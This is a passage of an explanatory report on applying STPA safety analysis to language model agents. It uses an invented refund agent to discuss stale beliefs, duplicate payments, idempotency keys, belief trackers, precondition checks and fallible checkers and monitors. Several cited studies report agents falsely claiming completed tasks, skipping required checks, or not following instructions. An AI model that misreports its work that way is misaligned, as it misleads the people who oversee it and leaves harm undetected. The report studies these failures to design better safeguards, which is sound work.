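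A low rate of unsafe actions is hard to demonstrate. To keep the chance of one below 1% over 5,000 independent steps, the rate per step would have to be about 1 in 500,000. To establish this with 95% confidence, testers would need to see about 1.5 million steps without an unsafe action, under conditions that match real use.

An agent's steps are probably not independent. A false statement that the agent writes at one step can mislead it at many later steps, or the agent may notice and correct it. The steps also share the same model and instructions, so whatever causes one error may cause others.

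As an extreme example, suppose the agent makes an error at every step on one server in 1,000, because of how its owner names folders, and never makes one on the others. The average error rate is still 0.1%. But if the agent performs all 5,000 steps on one randomly chosen server, the chance of any error is 0.1%, compared with 99.3% if errors were independent. If it does make an error, it makes 5,000 of them. The expected number of errors is five in both cases.

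Leveson and Thomas similarly criticize older hazard analysis, arguing that analysts can combine separate results only if the parts operate independently and are not subject to feedback loops. An agent is itself a feedback loop, so the 99.3% is an illustration of how small rates accumulate, not a forecast. It would be more reliable to run whole tasks many times and count how many runs contain the unsafe action.

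Randomness can also mislead the people who supervise an agent. Leveson and Thomas warn that automation can easily confuse people when it is nondeterministic, or when it usually behaves one way but differs in a few special cases. After watching 500 safe deletions, a supervisor may conclude that the file-cleaning agent always checks for another copy. STPA can already represent this flaw in the supervisor's process model.

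### A control algorithm that nobody specified

The lack of a specified algorithm is harder to reconcile with the handbook. Leveson and Thomas list three kinds of flaw in a control algorithm, all of which refer to a "specified" algorithm: its implementation may be flawed, the algorithm may be flawed, or it may become inadequate over time because of changes or degradation.

Engineers specify much of a language model agent, including the network's arithmetic, the sampling rule and the scaffold. Errors in those parts fit the list as they would in any other program. But no specification determines what the agent should do when a folder is called "backup_old" and the log has no record of another copy. The agent's choice depends on weights learned in training.

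The agent's written instructions are the closest substitute for a specified algorithm. Suppose they tell it to free up space without deleting anything important. An engineer can notice that the instructions don't define "important" and add a definition, just as an airline could correct a procedure that omits switching off a faulty brake computer. The instructions may also become inadequate later, for example if the company starts keeping legal records on a server that once held only temporary files.

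A flawed implementation is harder to analyse. If the instructions forbid deleting the only copy of a file and the agent does so anyway, its behaviour doesn't match the specification. An engineer could look for the faulty code in a brake computer, but a language model has no single line of code that contains the rule. The agent could also have deleted the file because it falsely believed another copy existed.

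Leveson and Thomas also describe the control algorithm more broadly, as the controller's decision-making process. This process doesn't have to be written down. They say that training, procedures and past experience may shape it in human controllers. Their examples include unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for flight crews, so STPA can be applied to controllers that have no complete specification.

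### How far the comparison with people goes

Analysts often know less about a language model than about a human controller. An airline can look up what it taught its pilots and test how they handle a particular failure in a simulator. A company that uses another firm's language model usually doesn't know exactly what text the model learned from or which behaviour its developer rewarded.

Written procedures are also a less reliable guide to a language model's behavior than to a person's. A pilot who has correctly worked out which switch a procedure requires will normally use it, but a language model may not, as the button game run by Schmied and colleagues showed. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will follow an instruction just because it can correctly work out what the instruction requires.

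Leveson and Thomas include law, insurance, culture and self-interest among the ways to control behaviour. A pilot who ignores a procedure may lose their licence or die in a resulting crash, but when a language model is the controller, legal and financial penalties fall on the companies that build and use it. Rewards in training can shape a model's behaviour in a somewhat similar way, but the model doesn't face new penalties as it works unless its developer continues the training.

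Analysts also know more about typical human errors than about those of language models. The handbook's examples include confusion about which mode a machine is in, overreliance on automation and reduced alertness when a display rarely changes. Leveson and Thomas recommend working with an expert in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. The list that Bellay and colleagues adapted for AI agents is only a loose substitute. Findings about one language model may become outdated when its supplier releases another.

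In some ways, though, a language model is easier to study than a person. Researchers can return an agent to the moment before a decision, change one fact and repeat the decision 200 times, which they can't do with a pilot. Those with access to the model's activations can alter them as well.

According to the handbook, engineers can check automation for the assumption that a command worked, but they can't do the same for a language model, which is more like a person in this respect. Testing every possibility isn't feasible because, as Hydari and Iqbal calculate, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> sequences of 20 tokens. Tests can show that an agent rarely assumes success in the situations tested, but not that it never will.

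### Is the design known, and who controls the changes?

In an appendix, Leveson and Thomas compare systems theory, the basis of STPA, with complexity theory, which researchers developed to study how independent agents organise themselves without a designer. They consider systems theory more appropriate for systems that people create, where "the basic design is known and changes are controlled", and complexity theory more appropriate for systems whose design is unknown, such as the weather.

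This is a preference rather than a strict condition for using STPA. The appendix also gives ease of use as a reason for choosing systems theory. Another chapter of the handbook applies STPA to organisations, where engineers design some of the rules but not the people who follow them.

A trained language model only partly matches the description. Its developers know its architecture and how they trained it, but they have to test it to find out much of what it has learned. They can't tell from the architecture and training, for example, whether the file-cleaning agent will mistake "backup_old" for a spare copy. Leveson and Thomas say complexity theory deals with behaviour that people can't design and have to study as it arises, which fairly describes this testing.

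Whether changes are controlled depends on who makes them. A supplier may test a new model thoroughly before releasing it, but the company running the file-cleaning agent may not know that the model has changed. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version among the reasons a hosted service may respond differently to what appears to be the same prompt.

The handbook's warning about aircraft software that manufacturers update remotely applies here too. An update can change both the control algorithm and the information it uses. With conventional software, engineers can compare the old and new code to help decide what to retest. But further training can change weights throughout a network, and engineers couldn't tell which decisions had changed by comparing the old and new weights.

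If the supplier offers dated versions of its model, the company can stay on one version until the supplier withdraws it, and can test the next version before switching. The agent's instructions, tools and stored notes can still change while the model stays the same.

An STPA analysis can treat the supplier as a controller whose control actions include replacing the model. The handbook's example control structure for a regulated industry similarly covers both development and operation. One unsafe control action would be "the supplier replaces the model when the operator has not retested the agent". The analyst could then look for causes as usual, such as a release notice that never reached the operator.

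### Extending the analysis into training

When nobody has specified the control algorithm, analysts can examine the process that produced it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems related to machine learning, after a search that returned 144. Only two of the 31 modelled development as well as operation. All 31 treated the trained network as a single component, without looking inside it.

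Qi and colleagues argue that this is not enough for machine learning, because the root cause of an operating error may lie in the training data, the training process or the network's architecture. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the network. It also represents the network's layers.

The case study is a car's emergency braking system that learns through trial and error. Its network estimates the future reward for each available action, and the system generally chooses the action with the highest estimate. Both STPA and DeepSTPA can identify that failing to provide the correct braking signal is unsafe. DeepSTPA then traces possible causes of that failure back through the system's development.

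For example, the developers might design a reward that omits a secondary goal, or choose unsuitable training settings. Inside the network, a layer might process its input too coarsely and lose important detail. The network might also estimate the reward for the best action incorrectly, perhaps because rewards were too rare during training or because it generalises poorly to new situations. The proposed remedies include more varied training data and extra reward signals.

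Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for such systems, but their evidence is limited. They graded both methods themselves, rating STPA's coverage of hazards and causes as partial and their own method's as comprehensive. They also rated DeepSTPA as high in cost and difficulty and STPA as low. The STPA results came from another team's analysis of a basic braking system. The comparison does not test whether the extra causes DeepSTPA identified lead to errors in a working car.

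DeepSTPA lists some causes as unsafe control actions. One entry is that a setting in a network layer is too large, with no mention of an action or the condition that makes that action unsafe. In the handbook's format, the developer would be the controller, and the entry might be "the developer chooses a coarse setting when the car must detect small obstacles".

Analysing how language model agents are developed would be useful. For the file-cleaning agent, one unsafe control action could be "the developer rewards the agent for freeing space when the training tasks do not penalise losing the only copy of a file". This could explain a poor decision rule without anyone having to read the rule from the weights. However, the analyst would need information about training that suppliers may not share.

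The analysis of layers would be harder to transfer to a language model. Engineers include certain layers in an image network to extract visual features, but they don't assign a layer of a language model to check for backups. In state-tracking experiments, Li and colleagues found models that spread one calculation over several layers.

### Which steps still work

Leveson and Thomas claim that the list of four forms of unsafe control action is provably complete. They don't claim this for causes, and they call their detailed guidance on finding causes "almost surely incomplete". So the main guarantees that a language model weakens are about checking the controller, as the table shows.

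| Part of STPA | Verdict | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: define losses and hazards | Unchanged | Losing the only copy of the records is unacceptable whatever controller causes it. |
| Step 2: draw the control structure | Needs amendment | Add the model's supplier and, where possible, its training. Record the model version and sampling settings. |
| Step 3: identify unsafe control actions | Unchanged | The four forms still apply. If the agent can run almost any command, the analyst has to group commands by effect, such as "delete". |
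| Step 3: turn them into requirements | Loses its guarantee | Engineers can write the same requirement, but they can't verify that the model will always meet it. |
| Step 4: find flaws in the control algorithm | Needs amendment | Examine the instructions, training and sampling in place of a full specification, and use repeated runs to measure rates. |
| Step 4: check how the controller updates its beliefs | Loses its guarantee | Engineers can test for faulty updating but can't rule it out by reading the code. |
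| Step 4: find faults in feedback, tools and the controlled process | Unchanged | Engineers can investigate these parts as they would in a conventional system. |
| Revising the analysis after a change | Needs amendment | Test again whenever the model changes, even if the instructions and scaffold stay the same. |

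## How can designers give an agent the information it needs and check what it acts on?

Leveson and Thomas derive a controller's feedback from its responsibilities. The designer lists what the controller has to do, works out which facts each task depends on, and looks for feedback that would show those facts. For instance, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it must be able to detect a skid, which it can do using wheel speeds and inertial sensors. A designer who started from the sensors already on the aircraft could easily overlook a fact that none of them measures.

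The procedure also works for a language model agent, but the designer can't confirm by reading code that the model will use the feedback. So designers also need ways to check what the agent acts on, or to limit the harm when it acts on a false belief.

### A refund agent

Consider an invented agent that issues refunds for an online shop. It reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and calls a payment tool.

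| Responsibility | What the agent must know | Feedback that could tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only items that qualify | Whether the item came back, when the customer bought it and what the policy allows | Warehouse scan, order record, current policy |
| Refund the right amount | What the customer paid and what the shop has already returned | Order record, payment ledger |
| Pay each refund once | Whether the refund is unrequested, on its way or paid | A ledger that includes pending requests |
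| Pass large or doubtful refunds to an employee | Its own spending limit, and whether an employee already has the case | Permission settings, the employees' queue |
| Tell the customer the outcome | Whether the payment went through | The payment provider's confirmation |

The third row shows why it helps to write down the belief before choosing the feedback. A designer who skipped that step might choose a ledger of completed payments, which can't distinguish a refund that is on its way from one nobody has requested.

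One unsafe control action is issuing a refund that the shop has already paid. In one loss scenario, the agent calls the payment tool and the payment system sends the money, but the reply never arrives. The scaffold reports a timeout. The agent takes the timeout to mean that the refund is unpaid and issues it again.

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refunds and 2% of its payment calls time out. In 60% of those 200 cases, the money has in fact gone out, and the agent retries 90% of the time. The expected number of duplicates is

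10,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 108

The agent also fails to retry 8 of the 80 refunds that really are unpaid, so eight customers get nothing.

If the ledger were always current and the agent read it before retrying, the agent would find all 120 paid refunds. It would issue no duplicates as long as it acted on what it read. But if 10% of the payments took too long to appear, the ledger would show nothing for 92 refunds, 80 unpaid and 12 paid. If the agent retried 90% of those 92, it would issue about 11 duplicates.

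Alternatively, the payment system could recognise a repeated request and refuse to pay twice. This would prevent all 108 duplicates without changing what the agent believed when it retried. If the system returned only an error, the agent might conclude that the refund had failed and offer the customer store credit instead. The shop would then have compensated the customer twice, the second time by a route the payment system can't monitor. Returning the original receipt would prevent the duplicate and also correct the agent's belief.

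Some of the measures that designers have tried or suggested correct the agent's belief, while others only limit what the agent can do.

| Measure | Does it correct the belief? | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading back the state | Yes, if the state is visible and the agent uses it | Tested on agents, mostly in simulations |
| Refusing repeated requests | Only if the reply includes the earlier result | Tested in simulations |
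| Timestamps and expiry | Not by themselves | Timestamps tested, expiry only suggested |
| State kept by the scaffold | It preserves a record that the agent might lose | Private memory tested, a timestamped store only proposed |
| Probabilistic tracker outside the model | It replaces the model's own estimate | Tested on two small simulated tasks and on market data |
| Asking a person or abstaining | Yes, if the person knows more | Abstaining tested on counting tasks |
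| Precondition checks in code | No, they block the action | A wrapper tested in simulation, rules derived from STPA checked only in a formal model |

### Reading back the state

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, provides the closest evidence for the refund example. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made some requests fail in ways that left it unclear whether they had taken effect. The study covers 25,930 runs and nine models, and software graded each run against a record of what had happened. In Li's billing service, repeating a refund has no effect, so the duplicates were actions such as second charges and second emails.

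When a request had gone through but the reply was missing, the strongest models nearly always checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. These runs included an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without it, the weaker and faster models produced many more duplicates.

Checking failed when the first request was still on its way. The agents found no sign of it and sent another, and the strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of these runs.

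Li proves that if a service can't recognise repeated requests, no amount of checking lets an agent guarantee that a task is done exactly once. Suppose the agent always completes the task within a time *T* if its first request is lost. It must then send the request again before *T*. If the first request is instead only slow and takes effect after *T*, everything the agent can read until then is the same as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore sends the second request in this case too, and both take effect.

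Waiting works if the designer knows the longest possible delay. If a request takes at most Δ to execute and the ledger lags by at most λ, an agent that waits for Δ + λ before reading the ledger can tell whether the request was executed. Li also tried delays that ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. With these delays, about 13% of requests would still be on their way after an hour. Even an hour of waiting per run prevented fewer duplicates than a service that recognised repeated requests.

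An agent may also skip a check that its instructions require. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a 2026 case in which an agent was booking travel and twice continued without taking the requested snapshot of the web page. It claimed to see the reservation details anyway, then created two real calendar events from them.

Scaffolds can make the check compulsory. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested this with four models on 13 computer-aided design tasks. Unverified false claims almost disappeared, and the success rate over 156 runs rose from 64.1% to 77.6%. The change turned 25 failures into successes and four successes into failures. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) also found fewer incorrect final claims when software checked the outcome, but no benefit for a GPT model that already reported its results cautiously.

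Checking each action separately can miss a failure of the whole task. *RUIBench* (2026) tests agents that operate robots. In its main test, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. In another experiment, telling the agent when a grasp or placement had failed reduced such claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed runs. Automatic retries lowered the figure to 75.0% but did not improve task success. The refund agent could confirm that a payment went through without noticing that it had refunded the wrong order.

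Many of the robot agents already had the evidence they needed. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. A second look at the same information can therefore help, but it requires another call to a model.

### Making a repeated request harmless

An idempotency key is an identifier attached to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and carry out the request only once. If every attempt at a refund has the same key, the agent can safely resend the request until it gets a reply. This would also help the eight customers who got nothing.

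When Li made keys available for every action that changes something, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every run that still had a duplicate, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. When software attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs completed the task without a duplicate.

The wording of a tool's description can affect whether an agent reuses a key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time. Designers can avoid this dependence on wording by attaching the key in ordinary code.

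The main drawback is that the service has to support keys, and a shop that uses another company's payment system can't add them itself. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report duplicates afterwards, since Li's agents said the task was complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

### Timestamps and stored state

A ledger reading from ten minutes ago may no longer be correct, so the scaffold could timestamp every fact it supplies. Timestamps alone are probably not enough, because they made the models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment only slightly better at judging when to check again. An expiry rule leaves less to the model's judgement. Once a fact reaches a set age, the scaffold removes it or marks it as expired, and the agent has to look it up again.

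How long an agent should rely on a fact before checking it again depends on the fact. A "paid" status usually stays true, but "not yet paid" can become false a second later. A designer could let the agent rely on "paid" for the whole conversation but have "not yet paid" expire before every payment call. Shorter expiry times require more calls to the ledger, and the agent still can't detect a payment that the ledger doesn't show yet.

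The scaffold could also keep its own record of each refund. Before a payment call, it would store the order, the amount and the status "requested". It would change the status to "paid" only after a confirmation, and to "unknown" after a timeout. The agent wouldn't have to guess between "paid" and "unpaid", and the scaffold could restore the record after summarising a long conversation. Baldelli and colleagues' experiments with private memory support part of this idea, but they tested whether agents stayed consistent with a stored secret, not whether a stored record matched events outside the conversation.

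In *Governing the Transition to Action*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes a more elaborate store for a simulated air traffic control system. A database outside the language models would hold the current traffic situation and record when each change was made and by which agent. A supervising agent would look for outdated sources and disagreements, and the system would act more cautiously when that agent found any. The agents could only read operational data and advise the human controller. Hildebrandt explains how the parts would fit together but does not report a test of the system.

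Scaffolds can also introduce errors. When Li's client software retried failed calls without telling the agent, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### A belief tracker outside the model

A designer could also have a separate program estimate the state. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a Bayes filter for this. The language model sees only the filter's probabilities, not the history, when it chooses an action.

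Their first test is a standard puzzle with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Opening the door that seems safe after listening once therefore loses 6.5 points on average, while opening it after two matching results gains about 6.7, not counting the points lost by listening.

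Without the filter, GPT-4o always opened a door immediately and succeeded in 32 of 40 games (80%). A version that described its beliefs in words did the same. When GPT-4o was given the filter's probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 games (95%). But when Chattopadhayay and Halder repeated this setup for 25 games, it succeeded in 21 (84%), so the advantage may be smaller than the first result suggests.

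In their second test, the agent looked for weaknesses in a simulated network of six machines. The filter made no clear difference to the score, and the average run used 23,010 tokens with it and 16,680 without it. The researchers nevertheless claim in the abstract that task returns were better in both tests. They also list six comparison methods and ten variations of the design, but they had the budget to run only two of those methods and three variations.

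A filter needs a list of possible states and the probability of each observation in each state. Designers can supply both for a refund, which might be unrequested, on its way, paid or paid twice. In the example with the slow ledger, 12 of the 92 refunds that seem unpaid have gone out, so a filter with accurate probabilities would give each one a 13% chance of having been paid. The designer could forbid a retry until that chance fell below 1%. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the filter's assumptions about its environment are wrong.

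Dixon deals with evidence such as emails, for which nobody can easily write down the probabilities. His framework treats the language model as an uncertain observer. The model reads the evidence and returns a probability *q*(*s*) for each state *s*. The filter combines this with its own prediction *b̃*(*s*):

*b*(*s*) ∝ *q*(*s*)<sup>*η*</sup> *b̃*(*s*)

The setting *η*, between 0 and 1, controls how much the model's answer counts. Suppose the filter gives a 60% probability that a refund has been paid, and the customer writes that no money has arrived. From this message, the model returns a 90% probability that the refund is unpaid. With *η* = 1, the filter's probability of "paid" falls to 14%. With *η* = 0.5, it falls only to 33%, so a lower *η* limits the effect of an overconfident model.

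Dixon tried the framework on daily share prices from 2021 to 2025, using four market conditions that ranged from "risk-on" to "crisis". The filter's beliefs shifted plausibly around major news events, but the labels used to check them came from rules of thumb. Dixon did not test the framework on an agent that uses tools.

He also proposes a risk score called Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*

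*H* measures how uncertain the filter is, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when it considers every state equally likely. *D* measures how much its beliefs have changed since the last step, and *C* is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Since *H* multiplies everything else, a filter that is certain but wrong gets a score near zero. The score could therefore miss the error in the refund example, where the agent is certain that the refund is unpaid.

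The language model's probabilities may also be poor. Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B to estimate opponents' hands in poker (*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*). Its estimates stayed closer to the odds based on the cards alone than to odds that also reflected the opponents' actions. Llama 3.1 70B is an older model, but a designer would still need to test a newer one before choosing *η*. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) avoids a fixed list of states by training one model to write claims with probabilities and another to act on them. Those probabilities still come from a language model, so they need the same testing.

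### Asking a person or declining to act

When the ledger doesn't settle the question, the agent can take no action on the refund and ask an employee. Li's agents could call a simulated operator who knew what had happened and answered after 15 minutes. But a real employee might see only the same ledger as the agent and make the same mistake. Asking helps most when the person has another source, such as the payment provider's records.

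An agent also needs to be allowed to say it doesn't know. Dip and colleagues' agents gave far fewer wrong counts once they could answer "cannot be determined". Similarly, the refund agent could tell the customer that the payment's status is unknown and that someone is checking it. The customer would then have to wait, even when an immediate retry would have been correct.

The number of questions the agent asks matters too. If it asked only when a call had timed out and the ledger showed nothing, employees would receive 92 questions for 10,000 refunds. If it asked before every refund, they might start approving requests without reading them. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, cite evidence that frequent notifications have this kind of effect, and recommend asking only about ambiguous or high-stakes actions.

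### Checks in ordinary code

A precondition check is software that examines a command before it runs and blocks it if certain conditions don't hold. The shop's software could block any payment that would raise the total refunded above the price of the order. The agent might still believe that a refund hadn't been paid, but it could not act on that belief through the payment tool.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a related design. They wrapped each tool in code that checks the actual state after an ambiguous reply and repeats the call only if the action has not taken effect. The check can return "true", "false" or "unknown". In 300 runs with simulated tools and one small model, some with the wrapper and some without, the wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions and left task success about the same.

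The comparison favored the wrapper, because the agent without it was instructed to retry failed calls without checking and to omit keys. The result doesn't show how much the wrapper would help a careful agent. The wrapper also resolves ambiguous results without notifying the model, so it can prevent a duplicate but leave the model with incomplete information about what happened.

The wrapper builds its keys from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a time slot. If the agent made a fresh call in a later time slot, the key would change and the payment system could treat the call as a new refund. A key based on the order and the returned item would avoid this.

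Doshi and colleagues propose deriving checks from STPA. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's medical appointment, and reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. They start with what each affected person values, identify the losses and the behaviour that could cause them, and then write requirements, such as that notification emails must not contain private information unless the user authorises it.

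Designers then turn each requirement into a rule that software can enforce on tool calls. A rule can forbid or require a sequence of calls or a flow of data, allow it without confirmation, or make the agent ask the user. For refunds, the software could forbid a payment without a recent ledger reading, require a new reading after every timeout, allow small first refunds, and ask an employee about large ones. To apply these rules, the software needs reliable labels for, say, which data is private and which tools can change outside systems. Doshi and colleagues would require tool providers to supply these labels.

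Doshi and colleagues have so far checked the idea only in a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analysis program searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length and found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them. This supports the logic of the rules, but the researchers have not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's calls.

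Their rules cover the order of calls and the movement of data, so they don't establish that the agent's beliefs are true. An agent could follow the rule "read the ledger before each refund" but get a reading that omits a recent payment, or ignore what it read. A rule that compares the refund with what the agent read would catch the second error but not the first.

### The checker has a process model too

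Any program that approves or blocks an agent's actions is also a controller, and its process model can be wrong. Leveson and Thomas give an example from aviation. Software prevents pilots from activating an aircraft's thrust reversers in the air, where they would be dangerous. On one landing, the runway was so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water, and the software did not register that the aircraft was on the ground. The pilots knew they had landed, but the software blocked the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

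The same can happen with refunds if the ledger records a payment when the shop requests it and doesn't remove the entry when the bank rejects the transfer. A precondition check would then block the correct refund every time the agent tried it. The designer should therefore give the checker its own row in the table of responsibilities and its own unsafe control actions, including "blocks a refund when the customer has not received one". Mansoor and colleagues warn of similar errors in their wrapper, where an incomplete check can treat partial success as success and an overly strict one can cause needless retries.

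Trackers are open to this objection too. Chattopadhayay and Halder admit that the algorithm in their earlier version accidentally left out the step that predicts how an action changes the state. Removing that step on purpose made little difference in their new tests, because listening doesn't move the tiger and the simulated network never changed. So those tests would not have revealed the mistake, which could matter a great deal for an agent whose actions change the state.

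A person can also be an ineffective checker because nothing ensures that they check regularly. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) recommends treating the language model as an unreliable component and adding controllers around it. The researchers designed a monitoring dashboard for an app that recommends hiking trails, then analysed it with STPA and found that nothing ensured that anyone would look at it regularly.

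Another language model can be an unreliable checker. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), models acting as judges often missed false claims of success because they took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. Hildebrandt adds that agents built on the same model are likely to make the same errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence.

Even so, a checker can be much easier to get right than the agent. The refund agent has to interpret customers' messages, policies and tool outputs. The check on its payments may need only the order's price, the amount already refunded and any pending requests, and engineers can read and test the code that compares them.

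To catch the agent's errors, the check also has to use different information from the agent's. With the slow ledger, the agent would retry about 83 refunds, 11 of them already paid. A check that read the same ledger a moment later would probably approve nearly all of them. A check based on the scaffold's own record would stop all 11, because the record would show that a request had already gone out. But it would also hold up the other 72 refunds, whose customers are still waiting for their money. Without a payment system that recognises repeats, the shop has to decide how long those customers should wait to reduce the risk of paying someone twice.
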